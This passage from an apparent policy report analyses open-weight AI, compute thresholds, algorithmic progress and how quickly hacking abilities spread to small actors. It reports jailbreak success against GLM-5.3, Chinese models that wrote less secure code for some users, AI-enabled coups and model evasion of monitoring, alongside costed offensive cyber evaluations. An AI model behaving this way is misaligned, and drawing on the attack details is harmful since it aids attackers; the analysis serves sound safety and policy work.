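| Helping a small group seize a state | Other groups have capable models for their defence | The small group may have a better model and far more compute |

### Dependence on a few Chinese developers

Countries that turn to open weights to escape American control usually end up with Chinese models. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that DeepSeek and Qwen dominate the use of open-weight models worldwide, and warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted them uncritically. An article in Lawfare compares Chinese models to the subsidised telephone networks that China built abroad. Ethiopia needed years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power over its network.

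Nobody can switch off a downloaded model, but it soon falls behind newer ones. A country that relies on Chinese models needs new releases to stay near the frontier, and Beijing can stop them.

In July 2026, Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The options went as far as barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic models freely, review frontier models for security and keep the most sensitive ones at home. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, says the draft export controls of October 2026 may mark a shift away from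 China's long support for open weights. Cutting off foreign access could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutes even more than the Chinese AI industry, according to The Straits Times.

China also has reasons to keep publishing model weights. Cheung and Wang explain that open weights help make up for the country's shortage of compute and give Chinese chipmakers a common model to design for. The first reason would weaken if China's chip supply caught up, which foreign users cannot influence.

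Dependence can also affect security. Gupta and colleagues cite tests by a US government institute in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak or hijack than American ones. Several of the Chinese models also wrote less secure code for some users than for others. A skilled user can look for such behaviour and try to train it away, but many users will run the model unchanged.

Some American writers want American developers to publish more of their models. The leading developers want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats. Gupta and colleagues propose granting this exemption if each developer publishes capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. Predictable releases would make it easier for businesses to plan around American models. But the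 developers also want to cooperate against distillation, which helps smaller competitors catch up. The exemption could therefore strengthen their lead unless the promised models were good enough to offset this effect.

Hedlin would rather have the US government pay for open models directly. It would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models met set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Federal agencies would prefer these models when they needed to customise a model or run it on their own servers. Closed developers could also sell smaller American developers the right to distil their models. Countries that distrust the US government would gain a second source of weights that no later order could withdraw.

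### When oversight protects the largest developers

People who fear concentrated power generally want more oversight of the largest developers. Davidson and colleagues want these developers to disclose what their models can do and how they use their compute, and they want both the executive and the legislature to have the expertise to check this information. The legislature should be involved because the head of state, who is one of the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, should not oversee the developers alone.

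Monitoring small actors can concentrate control of AI in a few firms and the state. A government would probably have to rely on cloud companies to find out who is running an open-weight model, and some of those companies sell AI services that compete with their customers' products. Monitoring could also push users towards closed models, whose developers can see every request. Either way, a few companies and the state would learn more about everyone else without becoming more transparent to the public.

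Restrictions on release can also reduce competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed models. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. If a similar model is available elsewhere, the restriction mainly protects the remaining providers.

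Amodei denies that Anthropic wants protection from competition. He admits that a ban on open weights would shield American AI companies from competitors, but Anthropic opposes such a ban. He would instead require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

Even the same test would affect open and closed developers differently. A closed developer can use filters and user monitoring to help it pass, while an open developer's model has to be safe after users remove its safeguards. This reflects a real difference in risk, but it also means that whoever sets the pass mark decides whether the strongest closed models will have any open competitors, which is a good reason to keep closed developers from setting it.

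Amodei also disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers and, like Pilz and colleagues, gives biology as an example. Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone turn a virus into a weapon would be a very dangerous way to limit its developer's power.

Davidson and colleagues propose limiting that power without publishing everything. They would share the strongest capabilities with several independent institutions, so that no small group had exclusive access. Developers would train models to refuse to help with coups, let auditors look for secret loyalties, and protect their systems even against their own senior executives. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person would command enough military AI to seize power. Davidson and colleagues also advise governments not to merge frontier development into a single project unless other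 dangers make it necessary.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends "responsible openness" for open-weight models, along with investment in technical safeguards and in society's preparedness. This would keep many models available to small actors, but the most capable ones might stay closed.

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power. They expect government oversight and contract terms built into the software to last longer, because no leader acting alone can remove them.

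## Does dangerous capability still need a large training run?

Much of the case for watching large data centres assumes that dangerous abilities first appear in the largest training runs. A disclosure Anthropic published on 4 December 2026 weakens this assumption. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and that better algorithms had done more than anything else to raise the abilities of recent models.

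California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, so their laws may miss some very capable models. Commenting on the disclosure the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that compute still matters but that governments should pay more attention to what models can do and how far AI contributes to its own development, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Anthropic had already proposed in June that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to a tenth of its current level, which would be 10^25 FLOP, the figure the EU uses.

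backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute. The word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for exceptions, however, and Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods discovered since then would reduce this to about 10^26. If so, the most capable models still come from the largest runs, but a run of a given size soon produces a model that recently needed a larger run.

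### The price of one run and the price of getting there

At the chip speed assumed earlier, a $100 million run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. A company with 256 H100s would need 31 years for that run and three years for one of 10^25 FLOP. Lowering the threshold would therefore mainly add models from well-funded developers.

The price of the final run also leaves out the cost of the experiments behind it, many of which fail. Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, enough to pay for about 40 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Someone who knew exactly which data, methods and settings to use could skip the experiments and pay only for the final run. Anthropic has not published the new methods behind its recent models, or how much each method helped.

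A dangerous capability can be expensive to develop for the first time but cheap to reproduce. How long this difference in cost lasts depends on how fast other developers learn the methods and how much computing those methods save.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Epoch AI measures progress in algorithmic efficiency by how much less training compute a new method needs to reach the same capability. A method that needs a third of the compute gives a threefold gain.

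*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that nearly agree. The last column of the table shows how long it would be before 256 H100s, running for a year, could match a present-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. They can do about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, so the compute needed has to fall about 31-fold.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed halves every | Wait until 256 H100s suffice |
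|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 2.8-fold | 8 months | 3.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, from the prices of open models | About 3-fold | 7½ months | 3.1 years |
| Dario Amodei's guess in 2025 | About 4-fold | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| The top of the range that Barnett cites | 60-fold | 2 months | 10 months |

Estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The lower ones try to isolate the effect of better methods from other changes, such as cheaper hardware. The highest ones measure how small a training run can now reach a test score that a leading model reached earlier. A later model may reach that score because it learned from a stronger model's outputs, had extra training in reasoning, or saw material much like the test. The high estimates are inflated because seeing such material can raise the score without an equal gain in capability. They still measure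 what matters for misuse, since a small actor who wants a known capability can benefit from the other two methods.

The rate also depends on the ability tested. Evidence that it has become cheaper to train a model to do school mathematics is only weak evidence that someone can cheaply train one to plan a cyberattack. No estimate in the table measures a dangerous capability directly.

### What training compute misses

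When the EU drafted its AI Act, the main training run, called pretraining, accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team. More pretraining compute generally meant a more capable model, so total training compute was a reasonable guide to capability. Developers have since found other ways to improve models, many of which need relatively little compute.

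One way to improve a model after pretraining is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Its o1 model, which probably started from GPT-4o, scored 77% after training in reasoning and with more time to think. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that the added training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

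The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved in a similar way. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. A threshold based on total FLOP counts both kinds of training equally, even though reinforcement learning can raise ability much more per FLOP.

This may help small companies that start from an open-weight model. A tenth of the compute in the earlier worked example is 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which 256 H100s could perform in a little over three months. A single eight-chip server would need about nine years. A company would also need suitable problems and a reliable way to grade the answers, which is easier to find in mathematics than in biology.

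Distillation transfers ability from one model to another. In the most informative version, a strong "teacher" model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce those probabilities. The student learns both which token came next and which alternatives were nearly right. Developers who can see only the teacher's text can train the student on that instead.

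An early student model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta later distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth. A full count of a student's compute would include training the teacher and running it to produce the outputs the student learns from, but most rules count only the student's own training.

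Distillation reduces the computing a follower needs, but somebody first has to train the teacher model in a large run. If that developer publishes the weights, other people can distil the model as well as run it.

Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained partly on text written by GPT-4o, and producing its synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The EU counts this as training compute, but the revoked US order of 2023 did not. Models can also create whole practice tasks, with tools and marking schemes, as they did for Kimi K2. Reinforcement learning often relies on a separate reward model to judge the answers. Training and running that model may take a lot of compute, which current rules generally don't count.

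According to backslashN, McCandlish has clarified that Anthropic's figure of 10^26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning, so the figure isn't low because it leaves that out. The clarification doesn't settle whether the figure includes synthetic data or the training of any teacher model. Nesov speculates that one of the smaller Claude models learned partly from a larger one. If so, the smaller model's own training compute would understate the total compute needed to produce it.

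Users can also get more from a finished model by letting it think longer or giving it tools. The 100-billion-parameter model in the worked example needs about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning, or a little over eight minutes of computation on one H100. This adds nothing to the model's training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code makes Claude better at programming by connecting it to outside tools and databases. Small actors can use both methods with an open-weight model.

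For these reasons, Epoch AI considers training compute an increasingly poor measure of ability, but still sees some use for it, partly because the most capable models will probably keep coming from the biggest spenders.

### The "Meek Models" argument

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that the advantage of large developers will shrink even if they keep spending much more than everyone else. "Meek" models are those trained on small budgets. The argument starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower loss means better predictions. In many experiments, loss has fallen with training compute roughly as follows:

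Loss = E + A × C^(-a)

Here C is training compute, adjusted for better methods. E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A and a are constants fitted to experiments. When a is small, loss falls slowly as compute grows.

Suppose a leader has k times as much compute as a follower. E is the same for both, so it cancels out when we subtract the leader's loss from the follower's:

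Gap = A × C^(-a) × (1 − k^(-a))

If both then get g times as much compute, k stays the same and the gap in loss is multiplied by g^(-a). With a = 0.1 and g = 1,000, that factor is 1,000^(-0.1), or almost exactly one half, so the leader's advantage in loss halves even though it still has a thousand times as much compute.

The leader may also grow faster than the follower. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, for everyone. The follower has a fixed budget, so it gains only from these methods and from chips, whose performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The leader gets the same methods and also uses five times as much training compute each year as the year before, in line with the recent trend. Counting both methods and compute, the follower gains a thousandfold in about 4.6 years, while the leader gains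 about 265,000-fold. In the table, the follower's avoidable loss (its loss above E) is 1 today.

| Situation | Follower's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, with a thousandfold difference in compute | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both gain a thousandfold | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The follower gains a thousandfold and the leader 265,000-fold | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

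The gap shrinks even in the last case. The leader's loss cannot fall below E, so the gap can never exceed the follower's avoidable loss, which keeps falling. How fast the gap shrinks depends heavily on a. If a were 0.05, a thousandfold gain for both would shrink the gap by only about 30%.

### From loss to ability

A small difference in loss can still mean a large difference in what models can do. In the second row of the table, the leader's avoidable loss is half the follower's, just as it was at the start. Suppose a model's chance of a serious mistake at each step of a task is proportional to its avoidable loss, and that the follower starts at 2% and the leader at 1%. On a 300-step task that fails if the model makes any serious mistake, the follower succeeds 0.2% of the time and the leader 5%. After both get a thousand times as much compute, their error rates fall to 1% and 0.5%, and the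 follower succeeds 5% of the time and the leader 22%. The gap between their success rates more than triples even though the gap in loss halves.

This example exaggerates the effect, because real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes. It also shows why a continuing lead may not protect anyone. A person who wants to commit a particular crime needs only a model good enough for that crime, and if both models keep improving, the follower will eventually succeed at this task most of the time too.

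The recent disclosures provide more direct evidence that a model's loss doesn't always predict its ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly equal losses, GPT-4o, which scored 127, and o3, which scored 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

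These comparisons are imperfect because testers used different settings for different models, but they show that the formula behind "Meek Models" leaves out a large part of recent progress. Reinforcement learning could widen the leaders' advantage if larger budgets keep producing gains, or help followers if the methods spread and work well on open-weight models. The formula can't be used to predict which will happen because it covers only pretraining loss.

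### Methods that work better at large scale

The efficiency estimates also assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in runs of every size, but some methods help large runs much more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compare the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM, which processes text one token at a time. In runs of about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the Transformer for the same result. At 10^17 FLOP, it needed 28 times as much. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 gives a ratio of about 91.

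The Transformer's advantage roughly doubled with every tenfold increase in compute. A researcher who kept running small experiments would have gained much less from it than one who moved to larger runs. Some of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may therefore come from developers training larger models, on which the new methods work better. If so, efficiency improves more slowly for someone whose compute never grows.

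The Transformer itself no longer gives large developers this kind of advantage over small ones. An H100 can do 10^17 FLOP in about four minutes, so even a hobbyist now works far above the scale of these experiments. New methods would have to show a similar pattern at 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP to keep small companies behind. That may be happening, but the leading developers keep most of the relevant results secret.

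### Computing for research

A developer also needs computing power to discover better methods. Researchers test ideas in small training runs, then repeat the promising ones at larger scale to check whether the benefit lasts. A final run that uses little computing power may therefore depend on research that used a great deal of it.

The best recent evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and developers. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team examined training compute, staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.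 METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the tests are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4-fold. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, unlike much real work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration is much easier to see when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

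Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why doubling the pace takes so much more research. Cotra treats a model's ability as depending on training compute times a "compute multiplier", the gain from better methods. If growth in training compute stays the same, the multiplier has to grow more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute doesn't increase, making discoveries two to three times faster takes about four to nine times as much labour.

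Karthik Tadepalli doubts that experiment compute stayed the same. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, they will have far more ideas to test, and the company has good reason to give them ten times as much computing. Progress then becomes ten times as fast. Based on the exponents, 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from computing. Applying this split to METR's estimate would attribute 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to research compute and 20% to other causes.

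Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from what a sensible company would do, but Anthropic may not have done that. Chips are scarce, and using more of them for experiments leaves fewer for customers. If compute gets much more expensive as a company uses more, AI deserves a larger share of the credit. Still, METR ruled out growth in training compute, which is different from research compute. One employee told METR that "ideas & compute" were now the only bottlenecks.

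Greenblatt's formula also gives a rough estimate of how much extra compute speeds up research. If Anthropic used 60% of its estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025, in line with its spending that year, it had about 2,800 times as much research compute as a company with 256 H100s. With equally productive staff, Anthropic would discover better methods about 35 times as fast, according to the formula. Nobody has tested the formula across such a wide range, so this is only an illustration.

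A small company does not have to make every discovery itself. It can read published papers, study open-weight models or hire people from a leading developer. Research compute helps a leader make discoveries first, but the leader has them to itself only while they stay secret. Anthropic evidently considers losing that secrecy a risk. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

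### Auditing a developer's total compute

A regulator that examines only final training runs sees little of what a leading developer does with its computing power. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 69 million H100-hours. Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025 could supply about 10 billion H100-hours a year, so one such run would use less than 1% of the annual total.

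Some proposals would therefore cover all of a developer's computing. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate their computing, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well people oversee the company's AI agents. Anthropic published its own figures and said it would host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would check its safety practices, report incidents and monitor the published measures.

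An audit could start with how many chips a developer owns or rents and how many hours they ran, which cloud companies' bills could help confirm. The developer would then have to report how much computing went into final training runs, experiments, synthetic data and serving customers, and auditors could inspect a sample of the jobs. A developer could no longer avoid attention by producing its best model with a small final run, because the total would include the computing used for the experiments and teacher models behind it.

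The categories would be hard to define. When a copy of Claude writes training code for Anthropic's researchers, the computing is technically inference, but its purpose is research. As AI does more of this work, an audit that only separated training from inference would miss the activity that worries people most. Auditors would need to know each job's purpose as well as its size, which would require access to some of the company's most valuable secrets.

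Tadepalli thinks the importance of research compute strengthens the case for rules that restrict it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit in November 2026. Developers would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and would cross each one only when they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomed the disclosure of OpenAI's loss data but warned against relying on loss, because it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would combine tests of a model's abilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to AI research.

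METR's study suggests that outsiders with inside access can learn useful things. It also shows a weakness of voluntary arrangements, since Anthropic could decide which evidence the public saw. A law could give auditors the right to report more to a regulator while keeping commercial secrets from competitors.

### Training across many sites

Decentralised training could weaken oversight in a different way, by removing the need for one large site. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using chips on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. In 2025 the company made INTELLECT-2 by using scattered computers for reinforcement learning on a larger existing model. Reinforcement learning suits separate sites because much of the work is generating answers,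 which machines can do independently.

These projects show that ordinary network links can support useful training, but not that a small group could train a frontier model. Heim and Pilz point out that few organisations own enough chips for a very large run. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs at least 29,000 H100s, whether they are in one building or in 3,600 separate servers. Pooling that many servers would take a lot of money or the cooperation of many owners. Most small actors will still find it far easier to download a model that someone else has trained.

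## How soon do frontier abilities reach small actors?

Few small actors can train a strong model, so most have to wait until somebody publishes one. The diffusion lag is the time between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its availability to a given group of small actors. The lag depends on the hardware they can get, although people often quote it as a single number. It is shortest for someone who can run an open-weight model of any size, longer for someone who can afford one server, and longest for someone with only a laptop or a gaming card.

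Many small actors can use a frontier model through the developer's online service as soon as it comes out. The lag is the time until they can get a copy that the developer cannot filter or withdraw.

### The lag to any open-weight model

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model published by then and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap in scores was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points for the period since January 2023. The increase is small, and an average over almost three years can conceal large changes within that period, so the comparison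 is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind.

Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up when the closed model was "not significantly better". To test this, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and checked whether the open-weight model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. If the open-weight model's score has to be higher outright, the average lag rises to six months. The more lenient 5% rule also favours models with few test results, because their scores are more uncertain and overlap more with those of better models.

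Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot AI released it in April 2026. That was higher than GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release.

A more recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026), uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It measures each major open-weight model's lag as the number of days between its public release and that of the first closed model to match its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 130 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

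These figures show the lag at its lowest, because it grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If a model comes out 60 days behind and the next one follows 90 days later, the lag rises from 60 days to 150 and averages 105. Raschka's two months at release and Epoch AI's average of four months therefore disagree less than they seem to.

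Both indexes probably make open-weight models look somewhat better than they are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores.

### Tests of hacking ability

General scores may not predict how soon a particular dangerous ability will spread. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability directly. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag for open-weight models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

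The institute used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking encryption. People with a technical background but little security experience could do 18 of them, while eight normally required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag | Cost per task, open and closed |
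|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 and $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 and $12.50 |

The costs cover only tasks that both models solved every time, at the developers' advertised prices.

AISI also ran longer exercises. In one called "The Last Ones", the model has to break into a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even at release. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has only a few long exercises.

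The institute did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so an attacker who adapted one to hacking might do better. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes all the models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-protected company.

### A short lag and a wide gap

Later in July, the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 together. Their results at first seem to contradict the short lag. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's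 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

In the most serious outcome, the attacker can run any program on the target machine. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it for 20 on average. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

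A lag counts months and a gap measures ability, so a short lag can go with a wide gap if the frontier has just moved quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) contains figures that show how one converts into the other. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months:

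Ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, so an open-weight model 4.4 months behind it should succeed as often on tasks of about 7 hours. If the frontier had moved twice as fast, the same lag would reduce that to about 4 hours.

Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2 had matched older closed models. Kimi K3 came out three months after the April models, so a lag of four to seven months would on its own lead us to expect that it could not match them yet.

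The lag also depends on the skill being tested. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on Raschka's general index but was comparatively weak at building attacks. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have distilled Kimi K3 from Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so those answers would have taught Kimi K3 little about it. This would explain the difference, but the explanation rests partly on a US official's accusation that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model.

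GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern, with a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. An analyst therefore cannot estimate a model's lag in hacking by adding a fixed number of months to its general lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind in a test of spatial reasoning that used photographs of IKEA furniture.

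The wide gap in building attacks had begun to close by September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Z.ai's next model could build complete attacks without human help, about five months after Anthropic announced the same ability in Mythos Preview. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's own figures also show a large improvement. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives GLM-5.3's score on the test with 41 browser flaws as 54%, compared with 78% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. On a separate test of finding flaws, the two models were level.

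In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry combined several hacking tests and ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in October 2026. The lag of six to seven months behind closed frontier models is at the upper end of what AISI found in July. Open-weight models improved a great deal over the summer, and GLM-5.3 is much stronger than GLM-5.2, but closed frontier models improved too.

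### The lag to a model that runs on one server

A small actor can run a published model only if it can get the necessary hardware. Kimi K3 needs three servers with eight H100s each, or one server with the newest chips. At the earlier estimate of about $9 an hour for an H100 server, three would cost about $650 a day, which a small company can afford. Irregular, a security firm, ran its own copy of Kimi K3 for the tests described in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

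Somebody limited to one older server must use a smaller model. At 4 bits, GLM-5.3 (about 700 billion parameters) takes up roughly 350 gigabytes, and Ergo (1.1 trillion) takes up 550. Both fit within the 640 gigabytes of memory on an eight-H100 server, though Ergo leaves little room for the text being processed. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking, and Ergo was almost six months behind on general ability. Kimi K2.6, which also fits, was at least five months behind when it came out. Being limited to one older server therefore seems to add two or three months to the general lag, and perhaps nothing to the lag in hacking, because the best available model for hacking fits on the server.

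For occasional use, paying a hosting company by the token is cheaper than renting a server.

### How much a difficult task costs

A small actor with a copy of a capable model may still be unable to pay for a long task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tested could finish "The Last Ones" with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. On hacking and programming tasks, the number of tokens an agent needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take.

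The third column of the table applies the price that AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, $46 for 100 million tokens.

| Time a skilled person would need | Tokens an agent needs | Cost at GLM-5.2's price |
|---|---|---|
| A minute | Thousands | Less than a cent |
| An hour | Millions | About $0.50 to $5 |
| 20 hours ("The Last Ones") | At least 30 million | At least $14 |
| A week | Billions | $460 for each billion |

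These are small sums even for an individual, and DeepSeek V4-Pro costs about a fortieth as much per token. But a bigger budget helps only if the model can use it. GLM-5.2 stopped at about step 11 of "The Last Ones" on average, even with 100 million tokens available. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, so an attacker should expect to pay for about ten runs per success, or up to $460 at GLM-5.2's price. A model with a low price per token can therefore cost more per successful attack than an expensive model that usually succeeds.

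Real software is harder to attack than the exercise. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which researchers took fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users, and gave them to GLM-5.3. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to develop.

A criminal group can easily afford $1,000 for an attack that might work on many victims. Cost limits small actors more when every target needs its own long attack. Attacking a thousand company networks at $460 each would cost $460,000, and more if defenders blocked some of the attempts. Inference budgets therefore limit how many difficult attacks a small actor can make, but they do little to prevent a single one.

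Limits on tokens can also distort measurements of the lag. AISI found that newer models gain more from a higher limit than older ones. At the frontier, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the hacking tasks a model could usually complete from about 2 hours to 14. A test with a low limit may therefore make an open-weight model look closer to the frontier than it is. AISI checked for this in its July study by repeating the short tasks with 50 million tokens, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

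### The lag to a single consumer device

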